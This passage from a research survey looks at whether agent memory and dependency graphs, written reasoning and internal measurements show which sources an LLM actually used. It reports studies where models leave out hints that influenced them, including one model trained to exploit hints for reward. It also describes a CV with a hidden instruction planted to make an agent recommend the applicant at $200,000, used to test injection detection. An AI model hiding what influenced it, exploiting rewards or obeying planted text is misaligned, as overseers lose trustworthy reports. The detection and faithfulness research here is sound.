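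| Test | Model | Full text | Search over the text | Dependency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, all seven verdicts right | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 14.9% | 20.2% |
| ReviseQA, all seven verdicts right | GPT-4o | 16.1% | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| FactConsolidation, questions linking several facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 4.0% | 64.2% |
| FactConsolidation, questions linking several facts | GPT-4o | 6.0% | 13.0% | 73.8% |

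The full-text result for GPT-4o on FactConsolidation covers only the shortest series. In these tests the map supplies the answering model with current facts, so the tests show that tracking which facts still hold is useful. They do not measure how often the groundedness check correctly accepts or rejects a statement.

Replacing the supplied updates with ones that GPT-4o extracted from the raw text had little effect on accuracy. On ReviseQA, accuracy after two and after seven edits changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. GPT-4o recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps where an edit removed a premise that the conclusion depended on. On the two shorter FactConsolidation series, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points for the three models tested.

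Extraction is probably easier in these benchmarks than in ordinary conversation, because each change arrives as a clear edit or a new numbered fact. On a 13-turn conversation about a software failure, written for the study, Claude Sonnet 4 classified every operation in an utterance correctly 63% of the time, and GPT-4o 52%. Both scores come from the most helpful prompt and cover only the types of operation, not the links between claims.

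The map helped less in BEAM, a benchmark of long, open-ended conversations with no supplied updates. On questions where the speakers had revised a relevant premise, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with ordinary search. Where every premise still held, the scores were 0.347 and 0.353, respectively. He et al. used the extracted map itself to group the questions, so extraction errors could also have affected this comparison.

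One test of withdrawal used 64 constructed cases with the correct dependencies. Listing only the claims that rested directly on the withdrawn premise gave the right answer in 13 cases, while following the links all the way gave it in all 64. The proof already guarantees the second result when the links are correct, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. GPT-4o also answered all 64 correctly when given only the relevant chain, and 61 when given the whole case file of about 51,000 tokens. In these cases, the map's advantage was therefore speed and predictability more than accuracy.

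### When the model has to do the withdrawing

An agent without such software must itself work out what to give up. *NAQD Env* tests this but tells the model what each action depends on, which might be one premise or either of two. A message then reports that a premise has failed or that someone has revoked a permission. The model must suspend the affected actions, continue the others and resume an action if a later message repairs the problem. A program with fixed rules computes the correct response, so the benchmark needs no human or model judge.

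With the main prompt, the three models together suspended 59 of the 2,262 actions they should have suspended, or 2.6%. Llama 3.1 8B suspended none. Qwen 2.5 3B correctly suspended 33 but also suspended 39 that it should have left alone.

Across three models, three prompts and 350 scenarios, only one of 3,150 episodes fully matched the reference. This slightly understates how well the models handle withdrawal, because a full match also requires them to report illegitimate messages at the right moment. All three models passed a check that they don't suspend an action that has a surviving alternative, but a model that almost never suspends anything passes that check automatically.

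Fine-tuning raised the smallest model's share of correct suspensions from between 3% and 5% to between 63% and 86%, depending on the set of scenarios. A version trained without examples of surviving alternatives wrongly suspended 26 of 34 actions that still had a surviving alternative, while a version trained with such examples suspended none of them. Each version was trained only once, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. The version trained without those examples may have learned to suspend anything connected to a failed premise.

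The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their replies were limited to 384 tokens. GPT-4o's success on the 64 cases above suggests that a larger model can identify dependent claims when asked directly, though that task was simpler. The benchmark's results are therefore not a reliable estimate of how current leading models would perform.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tested how models revise their beliefs, using conditions from the AGM theory of belief revision. It gave seven models 2,400 synthetic scenarios in which new information might contradict what they had already accepted. The models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradiction, but they often changed more than they needed to and dropped beliefs that the new information did not affect.

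After several revisions, models both kept information that the scenario had retracted and gave up beliefs unrelated to it. A faulty support label produces the same two mistakes. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but deteriorated faster over a series. Performance over a series matters more for an agent that revises its notes for weeks.

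### Conclusions that depend on what is absent

A support label can be right about every source it lists and still fail to warn when a conclusion becomes false. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built simulated personal records to study this in *MemShift*. For example, an assistant might store "my important contacts are Ana, Ben and Chloé", where "important" means having had a certain number of one-off meetings within a recent period.

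The statement depends on the meetings with those three people and on nobody else having had enough meetings to qualify. The assistant can cite records for the first condition but not for the second. When a fourth person reaches the threshold, the stored list becomes wrong even though no cited record has changed. Database researchers call this the phantom problem. Even recording everything the model read would not help, because the record of the fourth person's qualifying meeting did not exist yet.

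Xu and colleagues tested a memory that monitored each group of records, such as a message thread, that contained a record the model had cited. It missed 16.9% of the items that changed after ordinary revisions to the records, and 32.4% after the user changed some of the definitions. It detected every change that came from a new definition, because it also tracked the definition's version, but it then missed later changes to many of the same items. Most of the missed changes involved records that arrived after the assistant had stored the item, or records that no longer fell within the time period.

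A second version monitored every record in the relevant source, such as the whole calendar. It missed at most 0.6% of changes, but it marked at least 99% of the unchanged items as possibly out of date. The context rule for taint has the same trade-off.

Doyle's system could represent such dependence, since a justification there can require that a certain claim is not currently believed, but the support sets in Choudhary's graph can't represent it. Choudhary's argument that a new source never weakens an existing support set holds for conclusions that follow from what the sources state, but not for conclusions that also rely on the sources not mentioning something. K may well be one of the latter, if the assistant concluded that the pump could run at 60 °C partly because it found no recall notice for the seal.

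Noticing a change is also only half the job, because the assistant must then work out the new answer. Xu and colleagues express the share of changed items that end up correct as

$$(1 - m)\,r + m\,a,$$

where $m$ is the share of changes the memory misses, $r$ is the share of recomputed items that are correct, and $a$ is the share of the other items that happen to be correct anyway. When users changed their definitions, Qwen3.5-9B gave the right value for 6.7% of the changed definition-based items if the memory noticed the changes, and 7.5% if it did not. With a program that applied the definitions exactly, noticing the changes raised the figure from 61.8% to 100%.

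Stronger models recomputed these items much better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 92% right when it saw every relevant record and 50% when it saw only a selection. Qwen3.5-9B got 7% right even with every record, so missing evidence was not its main problem. A low score after a withdrawal can therefore reflect either a poor record or a model that cannot redo the work, and a test that checks only final answers cannot distinguish the two.

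### Knowledge in the model's weights

In all these records, a source is something the software can point to, such as a paper, a message or a calendar entry. A language model also draws on what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights and has no entry in the record. Choudhary's test therefore shows whether the model would still produce a result after an input is withdrawn, but not whether the remaining sources support that result.

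| | Surviving sources support it | Surviving sources do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model still produces it** | The result should stay | The model fills the gap, perhaps from training |
| **Model no longer produces it** | The model overlooks good evidence | The result should go |

The test treats both cells in the top row as reasons to keep the result. That is right for someone who wants the graph the model would have built without the withdrawn papers, but wrong for anyone who needs every claim to have a source or must erase a person's data on request.

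One of Choudhary's checks suggests that such gap-filling is common for merges. In the main test, the model saw its earlier conclusion and judged whether it would still reach it. When the prompt instead asked an open question about whether two names meant the same thing, the share of merges that the labels appeared to delete wrongly rose from 11% to 26% after the retractions, and from 4% to 22% after the removal of the relation. Choudhary attributes the increase to the model judging from the look of the names and what it already knew. If so, the test marked many of those labels as wrong even though they were right about the sources.

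Using a second model does not solve this, since it may have learned the same facts. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with Sonnet on 91% to 92% of the decided cases, but both come from Anthropic and may share much of their training data. Having people read each affected result against the surviving sources would help. Choudhary prepared the materials for this check but has not carried it out.

When a test withdraws an invented fact, a model cannot fall back on its training, because it cannot have learned the fact there. The simulated records in *MemShift* and the scenarios in *NAQD Env* have this advantage, but they therefore cannot show how often a model falls back on its training when a real source is withdrawn.

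Adding the weights to the record as one more assumption, W, would be honest but not very useful. W would belong to every support set that relies on a step the model wrote, because what the model learned affects every such step. K's label would become {A, B, C, W}, {B, D, W}, and withdrawing W would remove K and everything else the model had derived. Nobody could withdraw just the part of W that came from one bad paper, because the label does not divide the weights by source.

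Retracted papers are especially hard to test this way because many remain in training data. A model may have learned a claim from the same paper that the maintainer later withdraws. If it then repeats the claim without the paper, the claim survives the test even though the retracted paper is its only source.

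## Evidence on whether recorded premises are the ones the model used

A graph built from a model's text records the argument the model wrote, but the model may have reached its answer another way. Suppose the assistant cites the maintenance log and the laboratory report for the type of seal, cites the report again for the temperature tolerance, and concludes that the pump may run at 60 °C. The forum post could still have influenced it towards that conclusion before it cited anything, and the text would look the same.

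An engineer who only wants to know whether the pump may run at 60 °C can still check each written step against the log and the report. But if the post turns out to be planted, the engineer needs to know which answers it affected, and searching the graph would miss this answer because no recorded step mentions the post.

Choudhary's withdrawal test also could not detect influence missing from the record, because it examined only results whose labels listed a withdrawn input. To find such influence, researchers have planted inputs with a known effect, edited the written reasoning, and measured what happens inside the model.

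### Hints that models use without mentioning them

The simplest test is to ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C only when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful record should include it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this design to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that such hints shifted models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely from task to task.

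*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, applied the hint test to two reasoning models. It added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Young, reasoning that left out an influential hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. Training with rewards for correct answers modestly increased how often hints were mentioned, then stopped helping. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

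Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The 41,832 runs work out to one run without a hint and six with hints for each model and question. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used a similar test to compare reasoning models with ordinary ones.

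| Study | Model | Influential hints disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as reported by Young | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic, as reported by Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| Young, lowest of 12 | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Young, highest of 12 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |

Newer models can do much better than the two in the Anthropic study, but a model's disclosure rate varies with the test, the kind of hint and the scoring method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one test and 59% in another. In Young's results, the average fell to 35.5% for one of the six kinds of hint. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The figures of 25% and 39% are therefore an even weaker basis for the fixed reliability ceiling that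 Gilda and Gilda took from them.

Young also counted keywords that acknowledge the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence internally and suppress it in their output. However, the thinking text is also output, so it isn't direct evidence of what happens inside the model, and a keyword can show that the model noticed a hint without showing that it admitted following it. It is safer to conclude that an assumption graph built from the final answer will probably miss more influences than one built from the full trace, which companies often don't show.

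These rates don't apply directly to ordinary premises. A model may have learned not to mention many of the hints, such as a leaked answer, whereas nothing discourages it from citing a data sheet. Young describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The hint test also misses inputs that only strengthen an answer the model would have given anyway. A model that discloses a hint may still misreport its other premises.

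### Editing the written reasoning

Hint tests examine one planted input. To estimate how later steps depend on earlier ones, a researcher can change a sentence in the reasoning and let the model continue. If $s$ is the written reasoning, $s_{-j}$ is the same text without sentence $j$, and $y$ is the original answer, the effect of the sentence is

$$\delta_j = P(y \mid s) - P(y \mid s_{-j}).$$

Replacing $y$ with a later step gives an estimate of the link between two steps. A researcher can also alter the sentence, for instance by changing 60 °C to 50 °C, or delete it and have the model write that part again. Each edit can miss a real dependence for a different reason.

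| Edit | What a changed answer suggests | Why a sentence that mattered may show no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The answer needed the sentence, or the gap confused the model | Another sentence repeats the content, or the model works it out again |
| Alter | The model carried the new content forward | The model notices the mistake and corrects it |
| Resample | Other ways of continuing lead elsewhere | The model writes the same claim again in different words |

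Small effects also take many runs to detect. If the model answers "yes" 80% of the time with a sentence and 70% without it, a test needs about 290 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing every sentence in a hundred-sentence trace would take about 29,000 edited runs, besides the unedited ones.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses a cheaper version, at $1 to $2 per model and task, to test 16 models on judging the sentiment of short texts and solving GSM8K word problems. It removes one sentence of the reasoning at a time to see whether the answer needs it, presents each sentence alone to see whether it is enough, and shuffles the order. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative".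 Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning scored above 0.2 on its main faithfulness score, compared with at most 0.03 for the general-purpose models. But a visible thinking mode did not always raise scores, since Grok-4 scored lower on the sentiment task with its reasoning mode on than with it off.

Removals alone don't show that a sentence is "decorative". A solution to a word problem often repeats its intermediate results, so deleting one mention leaves another. A capable model can also redo a missing subtraction from the numbers around it. Low necessity therefore shows that the model can reach the answer without the sentence, but not that it ignored the sentence when it was there.

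Deleting one source at a time also misses redundant sources, as NeuroTaint's check did. If the assistant answers "yes" exactly when the remaining sources support K, single deletions reveal only the influence of the log. Finding the other influences requires deleting combinations of sources, and the number of combinations doubles with each added source.

Shapley values, which divide credit among joint contributors, are more informative. The method adds the sources one at a time in every possible order and counts how often each source first makes K derivable. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites earlier work that used Shapley values to measure the importance of words in a model's reasoning.

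| Source | Does deleting it alone change the answer? | Share of the 24 orders in which it completes the support for K |
|---|---|---|
| A, data sheet | no | 2 |
| B, maintenance log | yes | 14 |
| C, forum post | no | 2 |
| D, laboratory report | no | 6 |

All four sources now get some credit. But the numbers, unlike a support label, don't show which sources work jointly and which are alternatives. They also describe what could support the answer, not what the assistant actually used. Suppose it relied on the forum post but would have used the laboratory report if the post had been missing. Deleting the post then wouldn't change the answer, even though the post was the premise. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports a related objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, that existing tests of faithfulness may measure the consistency of a model's outputs rather than its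 internal workings.

When a calculation is too long for a model to complete without writing anything down, the written steps should be hard to bypass. The intermediate results have to pass through the text, so changing one should change the answer. The variation between tasks in Lanham and colleagues' results fits this argument but doesn't establish it. A direct test would make the same kind of problem gradually harder and check whether the effect of editing a step grows.

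### Errors in the model's computational graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, look for reasoning errors in the computation that produces each step. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. It replaces certain layers of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, which are trained substitutes that do roughly the same computation using a small number of active features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can interpret, such as multiplication.
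2. For each written step, it builds a graph of how words in the context and active features influenced the model's output at the end of the step.
3. It summarises the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected.
4. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

Zhao and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 50%.

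| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best alternative | Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.2% | 76% | 59% | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 92% | 76% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70% | 63% | 80% |

The computation clearly contains information about errors that the alternatives miss, but the results in the last column are too poor for everyday use. At that setting, only about 8% of flagged GSM8K steps would be wrong, barely more than the 6.6% among all steps. The signs of error also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57% on GSM8K, lower than a simple measure based on the model's output. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance. Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a research instrument and say it requires too much computation to be a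 practical verifier.

In one case, the model was given the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), worked out 5 + 9 = 14, and then multiplied by 7 too early. The researchers used the graph to trace the error to a single feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two corrections show that such features can cause errors, but not how often this kind of repair works.

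CRV does not test inherited error. Zhao and colleagues cut each solution off after its first wrong step because their human annotators disagreed mostly about later steps. This made the labels cleaner but removed every accumulation error, the kind of error for which PARC's premise links helped most.

The graph also differs from an assumption graph because its nodes are words and features, and it describes how the model produced one step rather than which earlier claims that step depended on. One could add up the influence of the words in each earlier step and treat a large total as a premise link, but the experiments don't test this. The graph describes the modified model with transcoders, so it is evidence about the original model only to the extent that the two compute in the same way.

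### Tool-call dependencies in the activations

In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) study something closer to an assumption graph. They ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent and recorded its activations, the numbers the model computes internally. They then trained a probe, a deliberately simple classifier, to tell from the activations at two tool calls whether the later call depended on the earlier one. For example, if a search for a customer returns the ID "123" and a later call uses "123" to find an order, the second call depends on the first.

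Across 1,129 pairs of calls, the probe's AUROC was 87%. The order of the calls alone gave 79%, because a call often uses the result of the one just before it. Adding comparisons of the text and tool names raised this to 83%. The activations therefore add information, but most of the probe's performance can be matched without them. On a benchmark where the order of calls was already a very good predictor, the activations added nothing.

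The advantage was larger for indirect dependencies, where one call affects another only through calls in between. Chain taint follows dependencies of this kind. The probe scored 98.6% on them, compared with 82.3% for order alone. Sun and Kazakov caution that the two tasks used different negative examples, and those in the indirect task may have been easier to rule out.

Sun and Kazakov ran two further experiments to find out what the probe had detected. Swapping one ID for another valid one barely changed the decoded graph, whereas emptying a tool's response changed it substantially. They conclude that the activations represent the structure of the dependencies more than the particular values. However, only 32 of 120 swaps changed a value that a later call would have used, so the swap test could have missed a small effect. They found the same contrast when they repeated the work on a second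 benchmark and held the agent's later calls fixed.

They then copied activations from one run into another at an earlier call. This shifted the probe's reading at a later call by at most 0.008 and never changed the agent's next tool call. So the probe can read the dependency, and the information moves forward through the model, but there is no evidence that the model uses it to choose its actions. The information may also be stored in several places, in which case replacing one copy would have no effect.

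Sun and Kazakov's definition of dependency limits what their work adds to a log. They counted a link when at least four consecutive characters of one call's output reappeared in the arguments of another. A program can find such links by comparing the recorded text, without access to activations. Taint tracking most needs activations to find links that leave no shared text, as when the forum post persuades an agent to ignore the laboratory report. Sun and Kazakov say that their definition excludes values that the agent transforms and calls that depend on an earlier result without reusing any of it.

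### Flow measured from the model's geometry

Geometric Information Flow (GIF) does cover influence without shared text. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the model's next token would shift if a passage of the input were slightly different. A model represents each input token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. GIF measures how much the next token $Y$ would reveal about a small amount of random noise $U$, with variance $\tau$, if that noise were added to the embeddings of one passage. This quantity is the mutual information $I(U;Y)$, which is zero if the passage has no effect on the token at that noise level.

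Calculating it exactly is impractical for a large model. Štorek and colleagues therefore approximate the model near the actual input by a simpler channel with a known formula. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ measure how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to noise in each direction, the score is

$$\mathrm{GIF}(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \log(1 + \tau\lambda_i).$$

They prove that this score is "locally sound", which means that

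$$I(U;Y) \le \mathrm{GIF}(\tau) + o(\tau) \qquad \text{as } \tau \to 0.$$

The term $o(\tau)$ stands for an error that becomes negligible compared with $\tau$ as the noise shrinks. For very small changes to the passage, then, the score understates the flow by at most a negligible amount. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly near the input, and the proof checker Lean 4 has verified it. The theorem doesn't bound the error at any particular noise level, and it doesn't cover replacing the passage with different words.

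In a simplified version of the pump example, suppose the forum post gives a temperature $t$, and the assistant says "yes" with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(t-60)})$. We apply noise with a variance of 1 directly to the temperature.

| Temperature in the post | Chance of "yes" | GIF score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 50% | 0.16 bits |
| 80 °C | almost 100% | about 0.000000001 bits |

At 80 °C, a change of a degree or two makes no practical difference, so the score is almost zero. But if the post had said 40 °C, the assistant would almost certainly have said "no", so the post determines the answer, as in the earlier example of implicit flow. The theorem still holds because it concerns only small changes. A low GIF score doesn't establish noninterference, which compares all possible inputs.

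A high score shows that the output is sensitive to the passage. In one of Štorek and colleagues' examples, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction scores 82 bits, the employer's criteria 27, and the rest of the context 16. The scores are best read as relative sizes. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry only about 17 bits, so 82 bits must be a sum over several tokens or a loose upper limit.

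The main test ranks input tokens by score and checks whether planted instructions or private data rank higher in runs where the agent broke a security or privacy rule than in other runs. The AUROC figures below are averages over six models, the first using the five highest-ranked tokens and the second using the top 50.

| Method | AgentDojo, planted instructions | MSB, planted instructions | AgentDAM, private data |
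|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 75% / 91% | 84% / 92% | 64% / 75% |
| Gradient of the chosen token's score | 73% / 90% | 84% / 92% | 61% / 74% |
| Attention | 56% / 84% | 53% / 76% | 54% / 57% |

GIF clearly beats the attention-based method but is barely better than the plain gradient. The plain gradient has no soundness theorem, so GIF's soundness proof accounts for little of its practical success. The test also measures dependence only indirectly. Štorek and colleagues note that existing benchmarks don't label which inputs caused each action, so the test relies on the location of the planted text.

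GIF can also select evidence for another model to judge. A language model shown only the one to three highest-scoring passages detected violations about as well as it did with the full record, or better. On the two benchmarks with planted instructions, showing it one passage used 63% to 73% fewer tokens.

Štorek and colleagues also used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to compute GIF scores for runs by much larger models, including one 200 times its size. Detection scores changed by less than one percentage point. This could make GIF usable with closed models, but the theorem would then apply to the small model, not the one that produced the run. If both models give the same results, the scores may reflect how the passage and the output relate as texts more than what a particular model did. However, a language model made the final judgement, which could have hidden differences between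 the two sets of scores.

### Text or internal measurement

The case for text-level graphs doesn't depend on faithfulness. An engineer can look up, dispute or withdraw a written premise, and grouping premises can show which are needed together. Anyone can check the argument, even if the model is closed. A partly unfaithful record can still be useful if it usually reveals the behaviour a reviewer is looking for, a point that Young attributes to Baker and colleagues. Internal methods produce a probability that a step is wrong, a link between two tool calls, or a number for the influence of a passage. None yet produces a claim with joint and alternative premises.

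Internal measurement is most useful when the model's text is least trustworthy, because it doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. An input that manipulates a model may also affect what the model writes about its sources, and the hint studies show that models often leave out influences even without an attacker. Internal measurement can also, in principle, distinguish two runs that have identical text but used different sources, such as the forum post in one and the laboratory report in the other, which editing the text can't do reliably.

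Štorek and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tested GIF against GPT-5.5, which read the text and named the tokens it considered influential. With the top five tokens, GIF's average AUROC was 80% and GPT-5.5's was 73%. With the top 50, the figures were 91% and 87%. GIF cost about $16 on average, and GPT-5.5 about $148. These results favour internal measurement for finding planted text, but, as in the main test, neither method had to predict what would happen if the input changed.

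A fairer test would have each method predict, for the same agent runs, which outputs will change when a given input changes. Researchers would then replace inputs with realistic alternatives, both singly and in pairs that support the same conclusion, and run the agent again. The results would favor text-level graphs if their recorded premises predicted the changes about as well as internal scores did, even for inputs that models tend not to mention. They would favor internal measurement if its scores predicted changes that the text missed, and did so better when computed from the model that acted than from a small substitute. Reruns cannot show which source the model used when the answer would be the same whichever it used. In those cases, the best evidence would be that intervening on the activations linked to one source changes what the agent does. Sun and Kazakov tried such an intervention,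 but it did not change the agent's behavior.
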